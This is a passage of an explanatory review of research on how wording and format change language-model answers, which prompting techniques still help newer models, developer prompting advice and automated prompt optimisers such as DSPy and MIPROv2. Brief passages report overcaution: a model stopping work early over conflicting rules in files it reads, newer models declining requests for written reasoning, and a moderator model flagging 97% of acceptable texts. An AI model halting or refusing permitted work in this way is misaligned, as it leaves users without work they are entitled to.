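Accuracy on a single question could depend heavily on the wording. GPT-4o's accuracy was 61 percentage points higher with "Please" on one question and 63 points higher with "I order" on another. Meincke and colleagues did not correct for making 198 such comparisons, but 17 of the 20 largest differences they list would remain statistically significant even under a strict correction that divides the 5% error rate by 198. A more serious concern is that the 100 answers may not have been independent. At temperature 0, answers vary mainly because of how the servers group requests,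 so those collected around the same time may be affected in the same way. Even if the differences are real, they are hard to use because nobody can tell in advance which wording will work better on a new question.

With the baseline prompt, GPT-4o did far better than guessing at the strictest threshold, which requires a correct answer in all 100 runs. It passed about 30% of the questions, while someone guessing afresh each time would pass a given question with a probability of $0.25^{100}$, or about $6 \times 10^{-61}$. Even at least 51 correct guesses out of 100 would happen only about twice in 100 million tries. The report nevertheless claims that the models barely beat guessing at this threshold, and the team's online summary, *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent* (2025), repeats the claim. Meincke and colleagues compare the 30% with the 25% of questions that a guesser would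 get right in a single run.

A baseline of 25% fits only a guesser who picks one option for each question and repeats it 100 times. A model that knows nothing may come close to this at temperature 0, favouring the same letter on nearly every run, but a single lapse would make even this guesser fail. The comparison also gives the odd result that GPT-4o mini, without the format instruction, was significantly worse than guessing at the strictest threshold and 17 points better at the loosest. The strict pass rates show that the models were inconsistent, which matters to anyone who relies on them, but not that the models knew little more than a guesser. The average over all answers would test that more fairly, because any guesser, consistent or not, would average 25%.

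## How much wording and format change the answers

Prompt sensitivity is how much a model's results change when someone alters the prompt without changing its meaning. The expert in the suicide-risk case saw this when he removed a duplicated email and his score fell. Between 2021 and 2024 several groups measured prompt sensitivity and reported very large effects. Researchers have since disagreed about how much of it comes from the models and how much from the methods used to score the answers.

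### Gaps from formatting alone

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the layout of prompts. For example, a variant of the template "Passage: {text} || Answer: {text}" might put the labels in capitals, replace the colon or start a new line for the answer. They wrote a grammar that generates such variants from lists of separators, spacings, capitalisations and numbering styles. The words stay the same, so it is hard to argue that the meaning has changed.

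Testing every format on every question would take too much computation, so the FormatSpread procedure uses half of a fixed budget to look for the best format and half to look for the worst. It begins with a random sample of formats and represents each one's unknown accuracy as a probability distribution. At each step it draws a value from every distribution, tests the format with the highest draw on a small batch of new questions, and updates that format's distribution. The spread is the difference in accuracy between the best and worst formats it finds.

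With ten formats for each of 53 tasks, the median spread was 7.5 percentage points. The largest was 76 points, on Meta's LLaMA-2-13B. For OpenAI's GPT-3.5, the median was 6.4 points and the largest was 56. The effect persisted with larger models, more few-shot examples and training on instructions. Format could also change which model scored higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points with one format, there was a 14% chance that a different format would put the other ahead by at least two points.

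If ten equally good formats were each tested on 1,000 questions, sampling error alone could produce an average spread of up to 5 points. Chance may explain part of a typical 7.5-point spread, but not a 76-point one.

Mizrahi and colleagues (2024) paraphrased the instructions for 39 tasks and tested 20 models on more than 6.5 million cases. The paraphrases changed both the models' scores and their ranking, according to Sadrieh's master's thesis, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026).

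In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) varied only the character that separates few-shot examples, testing 30 characters on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. Accuracy varied by 18 to 29 points on three open models and by 46 points on GPT-4o, which scored 79% with "@" and 33% with "?". The 46-point gap is a poor guide to the effect of a typical separator, because GPT-4o averaged 69% with a standard deviation of 8.8 points, so the question mark alone accounts for more than half the variance.

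### Proposed causes

Zhao and colleagues (2021) traced some of the variation to three biases. Models favoured the answer that was most frequent among the few-shot examples, the answer that came last, and words that were common in their training text. Their remedy, contextual calibration, measures this bias with an input that has no content, such as "N/A". Suppose the model gives "positive" a probability of 70% for "N/A" and 75% for a real review. Dividing each answer's probability by its "N/A" value and rescaling gives

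$$\frac{0.75/0.70}{0.75/0.70 + 0.25/0.30} \approx 0.56$$

so the review itself provides only weak evidence for "positive".

Lu and colleagues (2022), as described by Su and colleagues, found that reordering the same examples in a prompt could change accuracy a lot, and that the best order for one model often failed on another. Bertsch and colleagues (2024) found that order mattered much less when they gave models hundreds of examples.

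Min and colleagues (2022) reported that few-shot examples help even when their labels are wrong. If so, examples work partly by showing the model what an answer should look like, and the layout carries some of that information. Results from Su and colleagues fit this idea. In a task that required looking up an entry among the examples, the relevant tokens received more attention, and so had more influence on the model's computation, when the prompt used better separators. Telling Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, which separator the prompt used raised its MMLU score by 14 points.

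These explanations are plausible, but they do not predict which format will work best on a new model. He and colleagues (2024) compared plain text, Markdown, JSON and YAML on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) reports that no format was always best in their comparison, and that GPT-4, the more capable model, was less sensitive to format but still affected by it.

### The case against the marking

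Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from rigid scoring. For multiple-choice questions, common test software compares the probabilities the model assigns to each option and takes the highest, ignoring the model's written reply. But a chat model may be about to write "The correct answer is B", which makes a bare "B" an unlikely next token. The comparison then depends on small probabilities that have little to do with the answer the user would see.

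Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 templates for each benchmark that GPT-4o had paraphrased. They marked the replies with the usual software and again with an LLM judge, a language model that compared each reply with the correct answer. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 under the usual marking ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. The rankings of the four open models also became more consistent across templates, with the average rank correlation (1 means identical rankings) rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

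Ordinary software can also provide the remedy. On a set of mathematics problems, it could recognise equivalent expressions, and rankings were as stable with its marking as with a language model's.

LLM judges are also sensitive to how their prompts are worded. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini preferred the same response under two equivalent judging prompts on eight of ten questions, and GPT-4.1-mini did so on seven. Ten questions is a very small sample, and choosing the better of two responses is harder than checking a reply against a known answer. In Hua and colleagues' experiment, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge instead of Gemini 2.0 Flash made little difference.

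Hua and colleagues' human marking is better evidence against their broader conclusion. The markers checked replies to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. They reached the same verdict for every template on 73% of questions overall, but on only 52% of those from GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Hua and colleagues take this as a sign that templates hardly matter. But it also means that on about a quarter of questions, at least one template changed a right answer to a wrong one or the reverse, which matters to anyone who asks a question only once.

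### Typos, padding and added text

In *Brittlebench*, a study from Meta, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks in 15 ways. They tested eight models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. For each kind of change, their headline figure is the drop in score on the worst variant in the group. The averages below come from their results for individual variants. All figures are percentage points lost.

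| Change | Opus 4.5, worst variant | Opus 4.5, average | GPT-5, worst variant | GPT-5, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos, missing words, odd spacing | 6.5 | 3.2 | 9.3 | 5.5 |
| Padding at both ends | 1.9 | −0.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Added persona, emotional phrase or explanation | 1.6 | 1.0 | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Paraphrase by GPT-4o | 0.4 | 0.1 | 5.7 | 5.0 |

Typos and similar damage clearly hurt both GPT-5 and Opus 4.5. Added text hurt GPT-5 more than Opus 4.5. Padding barely affected either model, but five quotation marks at each end of the prompt lowered the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B's score by 22 points.

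The typo test gave each word a 50% chance of being altered, and few users type that badly. Still, the drop in scores reflects a real weakness, because a GPT-5 judge rated 99.8% of the damaged questions it checked as still containing everything needed for the right answer. On programming problems, the models often copied the typos into their code, writing "numbe r" for "number". Qwen-32B's score on these problems fell from 37% to under 1%, even though the intended logic was often intact.

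Without few-shot examples, GPT-5 lost between 4.6 and 5.7 points when prompts were paraphrased, while no other model lost more than 1.2 points to any paraphrase. GPT-5 also lost 3.7 points when the only change was added spaces around punctuation. The 95% interval for its worst paraphrase runs from 0.7 to 12.4 points depending on the mix of benchmarks, so one or two benchmarks may account for most of the loss. Romanou and colleagues ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning to save computing, so the result may not hold when it reasons at length.

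Hua and colleagues' objection applies to part of this evidence. Romanou and colleagues counted an answer only if the model put its letter inside a required tag. In one few-shot test with quotation marks, Llama-3.1-8B scored 11%, well below chance, probably because many of its replies were unreadable. Typos, missing words and extra spaces lowered Opus 4.5's score by an average of 5.1 points in the main results, but by 2.8 points in a separate analysis that left out unreadable replies. Although the two analyses appear to weight the benchmarks differently, unreadable replies could explain much of the gap. Asking for a chain of thought reduced the loss only from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

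The study is best known for finding that a single change altered the ranking of models in 63% of cases. This figure covers only the six open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Two of them were less than two points apart on average, so a small shift could reverse them. Any such swap counts as a change, although swapping two neighbours in a list of six leaves the rank correlation at 0.94. Padding with quotation marks or new lines changed the order much more, with average correlations of 0.63 to 0.67 without few-shot examples.

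### Stable averages and unstable answers

The two sides are partly measuring different things. Hua and colleagues mainly ask whether a model's average score changes from one template to another. Romanou and colleagues also ask whether the answer to each question changes. If $Y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, they split its variance into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_{\text{questions}}\big(\text{mean over wordings}\big)}_{\text{item difficulty}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Mean}_{\text{questions}}\big(\text{variance over wordings}\big)}_{\text{prompt effects}}$$

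Suppose a model answers four questions in four wordings each:

| Question | Wording A | Wording B | Wording C | Wording D | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0 | 0 |
| Score | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | | |

The answers to questions 2 and 3 change with the wording, but every wording scores 50%, so the standard deviation across templates is zero and the model looks perfectly stable. The variance of the four questions' mean scores is 0.125, and the average variance within each question is also 0.125. Prompt effects therefore make up half of the total variance of 0.25, which gives a brittleness score of 50%.

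Romanou and colleagues found scores for sensitivity to wording of roughly 50% for most of the open-weight models and above 25% for the two commercial ones. These are upper limits, because the researchers ran each version of a question only once. A model that guessed on questions 2 and 3 could produce the same table without being sensitive to wording. Running each wording several times would distinguish guessing from sensitivity. Harsher changes to the prompt would also raise the score, so each score applies only to a model and the particular set of changes tested.

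In a thesis, Sadrieh found the same pattern in fine-tuned models of up to 8 billion parameters. Sadrieh measured the gap between the best and worst template on each question, then compared the average of these gaps with the gap between the templates' overall scores. The gap in overall scores was, on average, 54% smaller, because different templates worked best on different questions.

Studies agree more about careful paraphrases, which usually have little effect on average results. In Brittlebench, they barely affected any model except GPT-5. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) tested four models on checked paraphrases of 262 questions about what to protect first, running each four times, and detected no reliable shift. In *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (Kamal, Patwary and colleagues, 2026), models gave their most common answer 91% of the time across paraphrases and 81%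 across changes of layout. Answers to opinion questions were less stable than answers to factual ones, especially when the layout changed (74% against 87%), so a single survey answer is weak evidence of what a model "believes".

Averages can still change a lot when a model has to answer with a single letter. *Safety-Flag* (2026) used Llama-3.1-8B as a content moderator, and the model wrongly flagged 97% of acceptable texts on one benchmark. Replacing the letters with "flag" and "do not flag" cut this to 33%, and rewording the policy cut it to 49%. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rate stayed between 16% and 24% under the same changes.

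Open-ended writing is harder to test, because small differences in wording can act as hints. In *AlienBench* (2026), Mistral Large 4's novelty score on a task about inventing alien creatures ranged from 5.2 to 8.0 across six wordings. But one wording described the creature as having "evolved" on its planet and another mentioned an "alien world", so the wordings did not all set exactly the same task.

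*Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026) covers 132,000 prompt variants and reports that prompts with higher scores also gave more consistent results. It recommends specialist terms and explicit instructions. Part of that link may be arithmetic, since a prompt that is right 95% of the time has little room to vary. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety testing, makes the safer recommendation that researchers publish the exact template, the model settings, the number of variants they tried and how they combined the results.

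### Training the sensitivity away

Developers can also fine-tune a model on many wordings of the same question. Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, compared ways of doing this on four models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They trained the models on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 others with different kinds of task, scoring the answers from 0 to 1 by word overlap with a reference answer.

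Using several templates instead of one helped the small models most. On Llama-3.2-1B, the worst template's score rose from 0.21 to 0.36, but on Llama-3.1-8B, several of the methods slightly lowered the worst template's score. Under every method, a large gap remained between the best and worst templates, up to 40% to 57% of performance.

More elaborate methods rarely did better. PPCL penalises the model when different wordings of a question lead to different output probabilities. CoIN trains the model to represent different wordings of a question similarly internally. On the Llama models, PPCL made outputs more consistent for the kinds of task used in training, but this advantage disappeared on new kinds. CoIN made the representations more similar only when the model saw the question with its answer.

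Training on several wordings also creates a conflict, because on 57% to 64% of the weights, at least two templates had gradients with opposite signs. Sadrieh tried to resolve this with a method called Prompt-TIES. Suppose three templates have gradients of +0.3, +0.2 and −0.4 for one weight. Ordinary training averages them to about +0.03, so the weight hardly moves. Prompt-TIES takes the sign of their sum, here positive, and averages only the gradients with that sign, which gives +0.25. It also ignores the smallest gradients.

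This roughly halved the variation on individual questions in the two small models, though it somewhat reduced accuracy on one of them. The advantage disappeared on the two 8-billion-parameter models, which Sadrieh trained with LoRA, a technique that uses fewer computing resources by training small added matrices and leaving the original weights fixed. Sadrieh suggests that LoRA updates cannot be combined weight by weight in this way. Nobody has shown that the method works on models of the size companies now deploy.

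The scoring method also affects these results. When Sadrieh ranked the possible answers by probability instead of scoring the generated text, the gap between the best and worst templates shrank on all four models. Hua and colleagues had found that ranking by probability widened the gap. The findings probably differ because Sadrieh's models had learned to give short answers in the expected form, which made the probabilities of those answers meaningful, whereas a chat model often puts its answer inside a sentence.

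## Which prompting techniques still work on newer models

Much common prompting advice dates from 2020 to 2023, when models rarely reasoned in writing unless a user asked them to. Researchers have since retested most of it. Asking for step-by-step reasoning now adds little, mainly because newer models do it anyway. Examples and background information still often help. Assigning the model a role, offering it a tip or threatening it does not reliably make its answers more accurate.

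### Asking for step-by-step reasoning

Asking a model to think step by step lets it break a problem into parts and use each step it writes as part of the input for the next.

Even in 2024, chain of thought helped mainly with mathematics and logic. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) reviewed published results and tested 14 models on 20 datasets. They found that on MMLU, chain of thought made almost no difference unless the question or the model's response contained an equals sign.

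In June 2025, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues at Wharton reported in *Prompting Science Report 2* that chain-of-thought prompting generally raised the average scores of non-reasoning models slightly. It also made their answers more variable, so they sometimes failed questions they would otherwise have got right. Reasoning models gained little or nothing from it, and according to Wharton's *Research and Insights* page, they took 20% to 80% longer to answer.

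In *ReasonLab*, Preet, Lin and Patel (2026) compared eight prompting techniques at IBM using the same multiple-choice questions and marking software. They tested each technique on eight models without built-in reasoning and four open-weight models with it. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with simply asking for the answer.

| Technique | Without built-in reasoning | With built-in reasoning |
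|---|---|---|
| Invent similar questions first | +4.7 | −0.4 |
| Make a plan, then follow it | +4.6 | −0.5 |
| Think step by step | +4.4 | −0.1 |
| Think step by step as a reliability engineer | +4.3 | −0.5 |
| Reason inductively, step by step | +3.9 | −0.2 |
| Repeat the question | −1.2 | −0.4 |
| Write a background document first | −1.1 | −3.0 |

On models without built-in reasoning, all five requests for reasoning helped by about the same amount, so it seems not to matter which one is used. On models that already reason, none of them made a detectable difference, and writing a background document made results worse. Different scoring could have changed these findings. Asking the model to invent similar questions makes it write several answers in the required format, and scoring the first instead of the last would have changed that technique's result by more than 30 points.

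Switching on built-in reasoning could help much more, raising accuracy by 12.7 points for GPT-5.4 but only 2.1 for Claude Sonnet 4. With reasoning on, raising the token allowance eightfold added between 0.5 and 2.1 points for four commercial models, which used at most a fifth of the larger allowance.

Written reasoning can still help even when a prompt asking for it adds little, because many models reason even when the user requests only an answer. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) show this in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*. They told 29 open-weight models not to show any working "under any circumstances", and a third of the answers still ran past 16 tokens. Not all long answers contain reasoning, but under a milder request, about two thirds of the long answers to mathematics problems did.

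The researchers also forced direct answers by writing the opening of the reply themselves and stopping the model after at most 16 more tokens. They tried both methods on Qwen4-Max, a commercial model from Alibaba, with its reasoning mode off. On 398 competition mathematics problems, chain of thought was 2.7 points more accurate than requested direct answers and 16.0 points more accurate than forced ones.

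A simple formula explains most of the gap. Let $C$ be the accuracy with chain of thought, $F$ the accuracy of forced answers and $w$ the share of requested answers that are long. If long answers are as accurate as chain of thought and short ones as accurate as forced answers, then

$$\text{gain over requested answers} \approx (1 - w)(C - F)$$

Qwen4-Max gave long answers to 79% of the questions, so the formula predicts $0.21 \times 16.0 \approx 3.4$ points, close to the measured 2.7. The 16 points may overstate the value of reasoning, because starting a reply and cutting it short can itself disturb a model. Still, the result suggests that reasoning remains useful even though requesting it now adds little.

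### Giving examples

Newer models often understand the task without few-shot examples, which can then get in the way.

Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested three models from 2024 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*. Mathstral, a small model specialised in mathematics, scored 83.8% with the question alone and at most 74.2% with solved examples from the dataset. Qwen2.5-7B scored 88.6% with the question alone and at most 87.6% with examples. (The paper's text gives 83.4% as Qwen's best score with examples, but its table has higher ones.) The general-purpose Llama-3.1-8B improved with examples, from 67.3% to at most 80.3%, but scored slightly higher, 81.4%, with "Let's think step by step" and no examples.

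Pushkin and colleagues suggest that imitating the examples' style distracts a model from the problem. Their data support this, since Mathstral's score recovered to as much as 83.6% when the examples were correct solutions it had written itself, or 85.5% if it had been told to think step by step while writing them. Some of the drop also came from how answers were marked. With one example from the dataset, Qwen2.5 scored 3.0% when software looked for the dataset's answer format, and 86.9% when a follow-up prompt asked the model to state its final answer.

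Examples that show only answers can also do harm by teaching models to answer briefly. In experiments by Ariel and colleagues, adding five solved GSM8K questions without their working cut the share of long answers from 44% to 4%. The models lost the benefit of reasoning, and the accuracy of requested answers fell by 5.7 points on average, though the accuracy of forced answers rose by 2.9 points. Anyone who adds examples to a reasoning task should therefore show the working as well as the answer, or test the prompt without examples. DeepSeek's developers recommended zero-shot prompts for DeepSeek-R1 because few-shot examples consistently lowered its performance.

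### The Rostock replication

In a University of Rostock study, *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions*, Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig (2026) examined how the value of prompting techniques changes from one model generation to the next. They partly repeated an earlier experiment in which models wrote Python functions taken from real software projects, and existing tests checked whether the code worked. They tested five techniques on 218 functions with three pairs of older and newer models, running each prompt three times, for a total of 19,620 outputs. They then dropped 23 functions because at least one model had produced no usable code, which left 195.

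The first technique was a plain request. The second added two examples of the function's inputs and outputs, and the third asked for step-by-step reasoning. The fourth, contrastive chain of thought, added two correct explanations and two wrong ones, which the researchers made by shuffling names and values. The last asked the model to express its reasoning as code. The averages below, calculated from the counts for individual runs, show how many more or fewer functions worked than with the plain request.

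| Model | Plain request | Examples | Step by step | Contrastive | Reasoning as code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 81.7 | +8.3 | −1.0 | +6.7 | −6.0 |
| GPT-4o | 82.7 | +2.3 | −1.7 | +7.7 | −2.7 |
| Qwen2 7B | 72.0 | −4.0 | −2.3 | −3.7 | +0.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.7 | +1.7 | −1.0 | +4.7 | −1.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 67.7 | +7.3 | +6.7 | +4.3 | +5.3 |
| Mistral Large | 79.3 | +9.3 | −3.0 | +9.7 | −3.3 |

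In the table, GPT-4o gained more than Qwen2.5 from both examples and contrastive prompts. This does not support Rudyk and colleagues' conclusion that newer GPT models gain little from these techniques or even do worse with them, while Qwen models continue to benefit substantially. The Qwen family looks better in the paper's main comparison because it measures the change from the older model to the newer one, and examples had made Qwen2 worse. GPT's gain from examples did fall from 8.3 functions to 2.3, which fits their conclusion.

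Most of these differences are also too small to trust. The largest, 9.7 functions, is about five percentage points, and the study reports no significance tests. The two Mistral models have 7 billion and 123 billion parameters, so size could explain any change between them.

Examples and contrastive prompts helped five of the six models, perhaps because they give the model information about what the function should do. Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped only Mistral 7B, which performed worst with a plain request. Rudyk and colleagues sensibly advise retesting prompts when adopting a new model. But the newest models they tested date from 2024 and none is a reasoning model, so the experiment cannot show which techniques work on the models of late 2026.

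### Taking a majority vote

In self-consistency, software puts the same question to a model several times at a temperature above 0 and keeps the most common final answer:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_y \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[y_i = y]$$

Voting over several attempts relies on correct reasoning leading to the same answer while mistakes lead to different ones. Suppose a model is right 40% of the time and spreads its errors evenly over ten wrong answers. Each wrong answer then gets about 6% of the votes, so a vote over 64 attempts is almost always right. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives an early example in which voting over 40 attempts per question raised the GSM8K score of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4%.

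Voting over more attempts can lower accuracy when the model gives one wrong answer more often than the right one, although the same guide states that accuracy keeps rising with the number of attempts. If the model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 50% of the time, a vote over 64 attempts is right only about 20% of the time. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that voting hurt small models on most of the hard science problems it tested. Neither agreement among a few early attempts nor the model's uncertainty about its tokens could identify the problems where voting would help.

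Built-in reasoning seems to make such shared errors more common. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched the reasoning mode on and off without changing the model's weights and collected 74,944 answers. With reasoning on, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match in all ten comparisons. Agreement among a reasoning model's answers is therefore weaker evidence that they are right. Weighting the votes by the model's confidence did not beat a plain majority vote in any of 280 combinations of method, dataset and model.

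More capable models also make fewer errors that voting can correct. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) found that gains levelled off early and sometimes reversed as the number of attempts grew, while the computation required kept rising in proportion. It recommends voting only on difficult problems. That is reasonable when a model's wrong answers vary between attempts, but on some of the hardest problems voting reinforces a common wrong answer, so a team should test it on questions with known answers.

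### Roles, tips and threats

Many prompts begin by assigning the model a role, such as "You are a world-class physics expert", in the hope that it will answer as an expert would. *Playing Pretend*, a report from Wharton, tested this on difficult academic questions and found no reliable gain in accuracy. Assigning expertise in the wrong field sometimes lowered accuracy, and assigning a role with little knowledge, such as a toddler, often did. An earlier study by Zheng and colleagues (2024) tested six models and found that roles had no significant effect in most cases.

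The IBM results are consistent with this, but they are a weak test of expertise because few of the questions suited the assigned role. Preet and colleagues used the role of a reliability engineer for all ten datasets, including those on medicine and mathematics.

These tests measured whether answers were correct. A role may still help set the tone or level of detail, and Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* recommends assigning one to focus a model's behaviour and tone. A company that wants its support assistant to sound patient has good reason to give it the role of a patient support agent, but shouldn't expect the role to make its answers more accurate.

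Some users also promise a model money or threaten it, hoping it has learned from human writing to try harder when more is at stake. In August 2025, Wharton's third report, *I'll pay you or I'll kill you — but will you care?*, found that neither tactic significantly improved results on difficult benchmarks. As with politeness, scores on individual questions sometimes changed a lot, but unpredictably. In the later politeness experiments, threats made GPT-5 nano much less accurate.

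### Supplying more context

The best reason to expect context to remain useful in prompts is that it provides facts only the user has, such as who will read the answer and what the user has already tried. The prompt must include these facts however well the model is trained, whereas better training can make a request to reason redundant.

The direct evidence is modest. Ghosh (2026), in *Less Back-and-Forth*, compared vague requests with versions that added a role or rules, the purpose and audience, and the format of the answer. Across ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, the average quality score rose from 5.67 to 7.50 out of 8. When the model asked one to three questions first, the average was 6.67 and the conversation took nearly twice as many turns. Scores for code improved most, from 4.67 to 7.83.

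The original requests were deliberately bare, such as "Plan a vacation in Europe", so almost any detail would have helped. For each model, one person both ran the prompts and scored the answers, and could see which version they were scoring. The study did not test the parts of the checklist separately, but given the other evidence on roles, the purpose and format probably accounted for most of the improvement.

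Anthropic also recommends giving the reason for an instruction. Instead of "NEVER use ellipses", it suggests explaining that software will read the answer aloud and cannot pronounce them. The model can then avoid other symbols that would cause the same problem. Anthropic suggests checking whether a prompt has enough context by showing it to a colleague who knows little about the task. If the colleague is confused, the model probably will be too.

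### What developers now recommend

The companies that make the models have withdrawn some of their older advice and turned other parts into settings. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, which also covers GPT-5.6, and Anthropic's guide include these changes:

| Older practice | Current position |
|---|---|
| Asking for written reasoning | Anthropic keeps this as a fallback when built-in reasoning is off. Several of its newest models may decline such a request. |
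| Telling the model to "think harder" or write several candidate answers | OpenAI calls this unnecessary in GPT-5.6's "pro mode", a setting that does more work before giving one answer. |
| Setting a token budget for reasoning | Claude 4.7 and later models reject it. Users choose an effort level instead. |
| Lowering the temperature | GPT-6 models do not accept a temperature while reasoning is on. |
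| Writing the start of the model's reply | Claude 4.6 and later models reject this. Anthropic suggests direct instructions or a setting that enforces a format. |
| Commands such as "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool" | Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 may overreact. Anthropic recommends ordinary wording. |

Reasoning effort is the most important of these settings. GPT-6.1 Sol, for example, offers five levels from low to max, and OpenAI leaves users to find the level beyond which better answers no longer justify the extra time and cost. According to Ariel and colleagues, the current flagship models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all reason by default and no longer let users switch reasoning off. Researchers therefore cannot compare these models with and without reasoning. If a developer also forbids them to write the start of the model's reply, they cannot force a direct answer either.

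Model developers now warn against instructions that describe every step. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* says older prompts often specify too much of the process because earlier models needed more help, and recommends describing the desired result instead. Anthropic similarly finds that "think thoroughly" often works better than a handwritten plan. The Decoder's *OpenAI says old prompts are holding GPT-5.5 back* reports that OpenAI advises starting again from the smallest prompt that does the job, although the structure OpenAI recommends begins with a role for the model.

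Anthropic still calls examples one of the most reliable ways to control format, tone and structure, and says they can also show a reasoning model which method to use. OpenAI advises keeping examples that express a product requirement or fix a measured fault.

Developers can run tests that outsiders cannot, but they publish few details, so users cannot easily judge how strong the evidence for their prompting advice is. The advice can also be specific to one model. For instance, Anthropic generally recommends asking a model to check its work, but advises removing that instruction for Claude Opus 5 because it makes the model check too much. Anthropic tells readers to retest any technique it describes for a named model before using it on another.

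General prompting guides are changing more slowly. *How to Ask the AI* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) still recommends assigning roles for conversation and using chain of thought and self-consistency for reasoning, without distinguishing models that already reason from those that don't.

### Context engineering

As models needed less help with wording, developers focused more on the rest of the model's input. Context engineering means deciding which documents, tool descriptions, earlier messages and notes go into the context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once. Anthropic's *Best practices for prompt engineering* (2025) calls it increasingly important and describes prompt engineering as its building block.

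The change matters most for agents. An agent that fixes software may read dozens of files and run many tests, and the results of each step are added to the context it uses to choose the next one. After an hour, the user's original request may be a tiny part of that context.

Anthropic's current guide recommends placing long documents near the top of the prompt, above the question, and asking the model to quote the relevant passages before it starts the task. For work that doesn't fit in one context window, it suggests having the agent write tests first and save its progress in files. A new session can then read those files, which Anthropic says sometimes works better than continuing from a compressed version of the old conversation.

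Extra text can also do harm. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra follows long instructions better than earlier models but is more sensitive to guidance in any file it can read. Unclear or conflicting rules in those files may make it stop work early. OpenAI advises developers to audit the files and say whose instructions take priority. Developers can also tell the model to quote any rule that makes it pause and name the file the rule came from.

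OpenAI reports that shorter standing instructions raised scores by roughly 10% to 15% and cut token use by 41% to 66% in a sample of its internal coding tests. It describes these figures as directional and doesn't report how many tests it ran or what it removed. It suggests starting with a prompt that works, removing one group of instructions, examples or tools, and running the same tests again. This procedure is easier to rely on than the figures because each team can check the result for itself.

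## Letting software search for the prompt

OpenAI advises removing one part of a prompt and rerunning the same tests, which software can do by itself. A prompt optimiser proposes a prompt, scores it on development examples, keeps or changes it, and repeats until it has used up its budget. The budget is usually a number of rollouts, where a rollout is one complete attempt by the model at one task. A person still has to supply the examples, the scoring rule and a first draft of the prompt.

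The first optimisers differed mainly in how they proposed the next prompt. *FAPO* (Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues, 2026) describes several of them. APE uses a language model to generate candidate instructions, then scores each one. OPRO also shows the model its earlier candidates with their scores. EvoPrompt and PromptBreeder keep a population of prompts that a model mutates, as in biological evolution. But a score shows only that a prompt did badly, so these methods have little information about what to change.

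### Declaring a task in DSPy

DSPy, the framework whose prompt outscored the human expert's in the suicide-risk case, separates what a program should do from the wording of its prompts. The programmer declares the inputs and outputs of each step. For a step that writes a search query, the inputs might be the user's question and a summary of the program's findings so far. DSPy turns the declaration into a bare prompt: "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query." An optimiser then uses the programmer's examples and scoring rule to search for a better prompt. DSPy's developers call this compiling, by analogy with software that translates a program for a particular machine. If the model changes, the programmer can compile again instead of rewriting every prompt.

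Letting software search for the prompt helps most with programs that have several steps. A fact-checking program might write a query, summarise the results, write a second query and summarise again. If only the final result is scored, a person can't easily tell which of the four prompts needs work.

### How MIPROv2 picks a combination

MIPROv2, a widely used optimiser in DSPy, chooses instructions and few-shot examples together:

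1. It runs the program on training tasks and saves the successful attempts. The inputs and outputs of each step become few-shot examples, which it groups into sets.
2. A language model writes alternative instructions for each step.
3. The optimiser tries combinations of instructions and example sets on development tasks, using a statistical model to decide what to try next.
4. It validates the most promising combinations and returns the best one.

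The statistical model is necessary because there are so many combinations. With 18 instructions and 18 example sets, a single step has 324 combinations and a two-step program has $324^2$, or about 105,000. The search begins by treating all choices as equally promising. After some trials, it divides them into better and worse ones and favours any choice $x$ with a high ratio

$$\frac{P(x \mid \text{better trials})}{P(x \mid \text{worse trials})}$$

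If an instruction appears in 60% of the better trials and 15% of the worse ones, its ratio is 4, so the optimiser tries it more often. This is a form of Bayesian search. The method's main weakness is that the model writes the instructions before the search begins, so failures during the search cannot lead to better instructions.

### How GEPA uses failures

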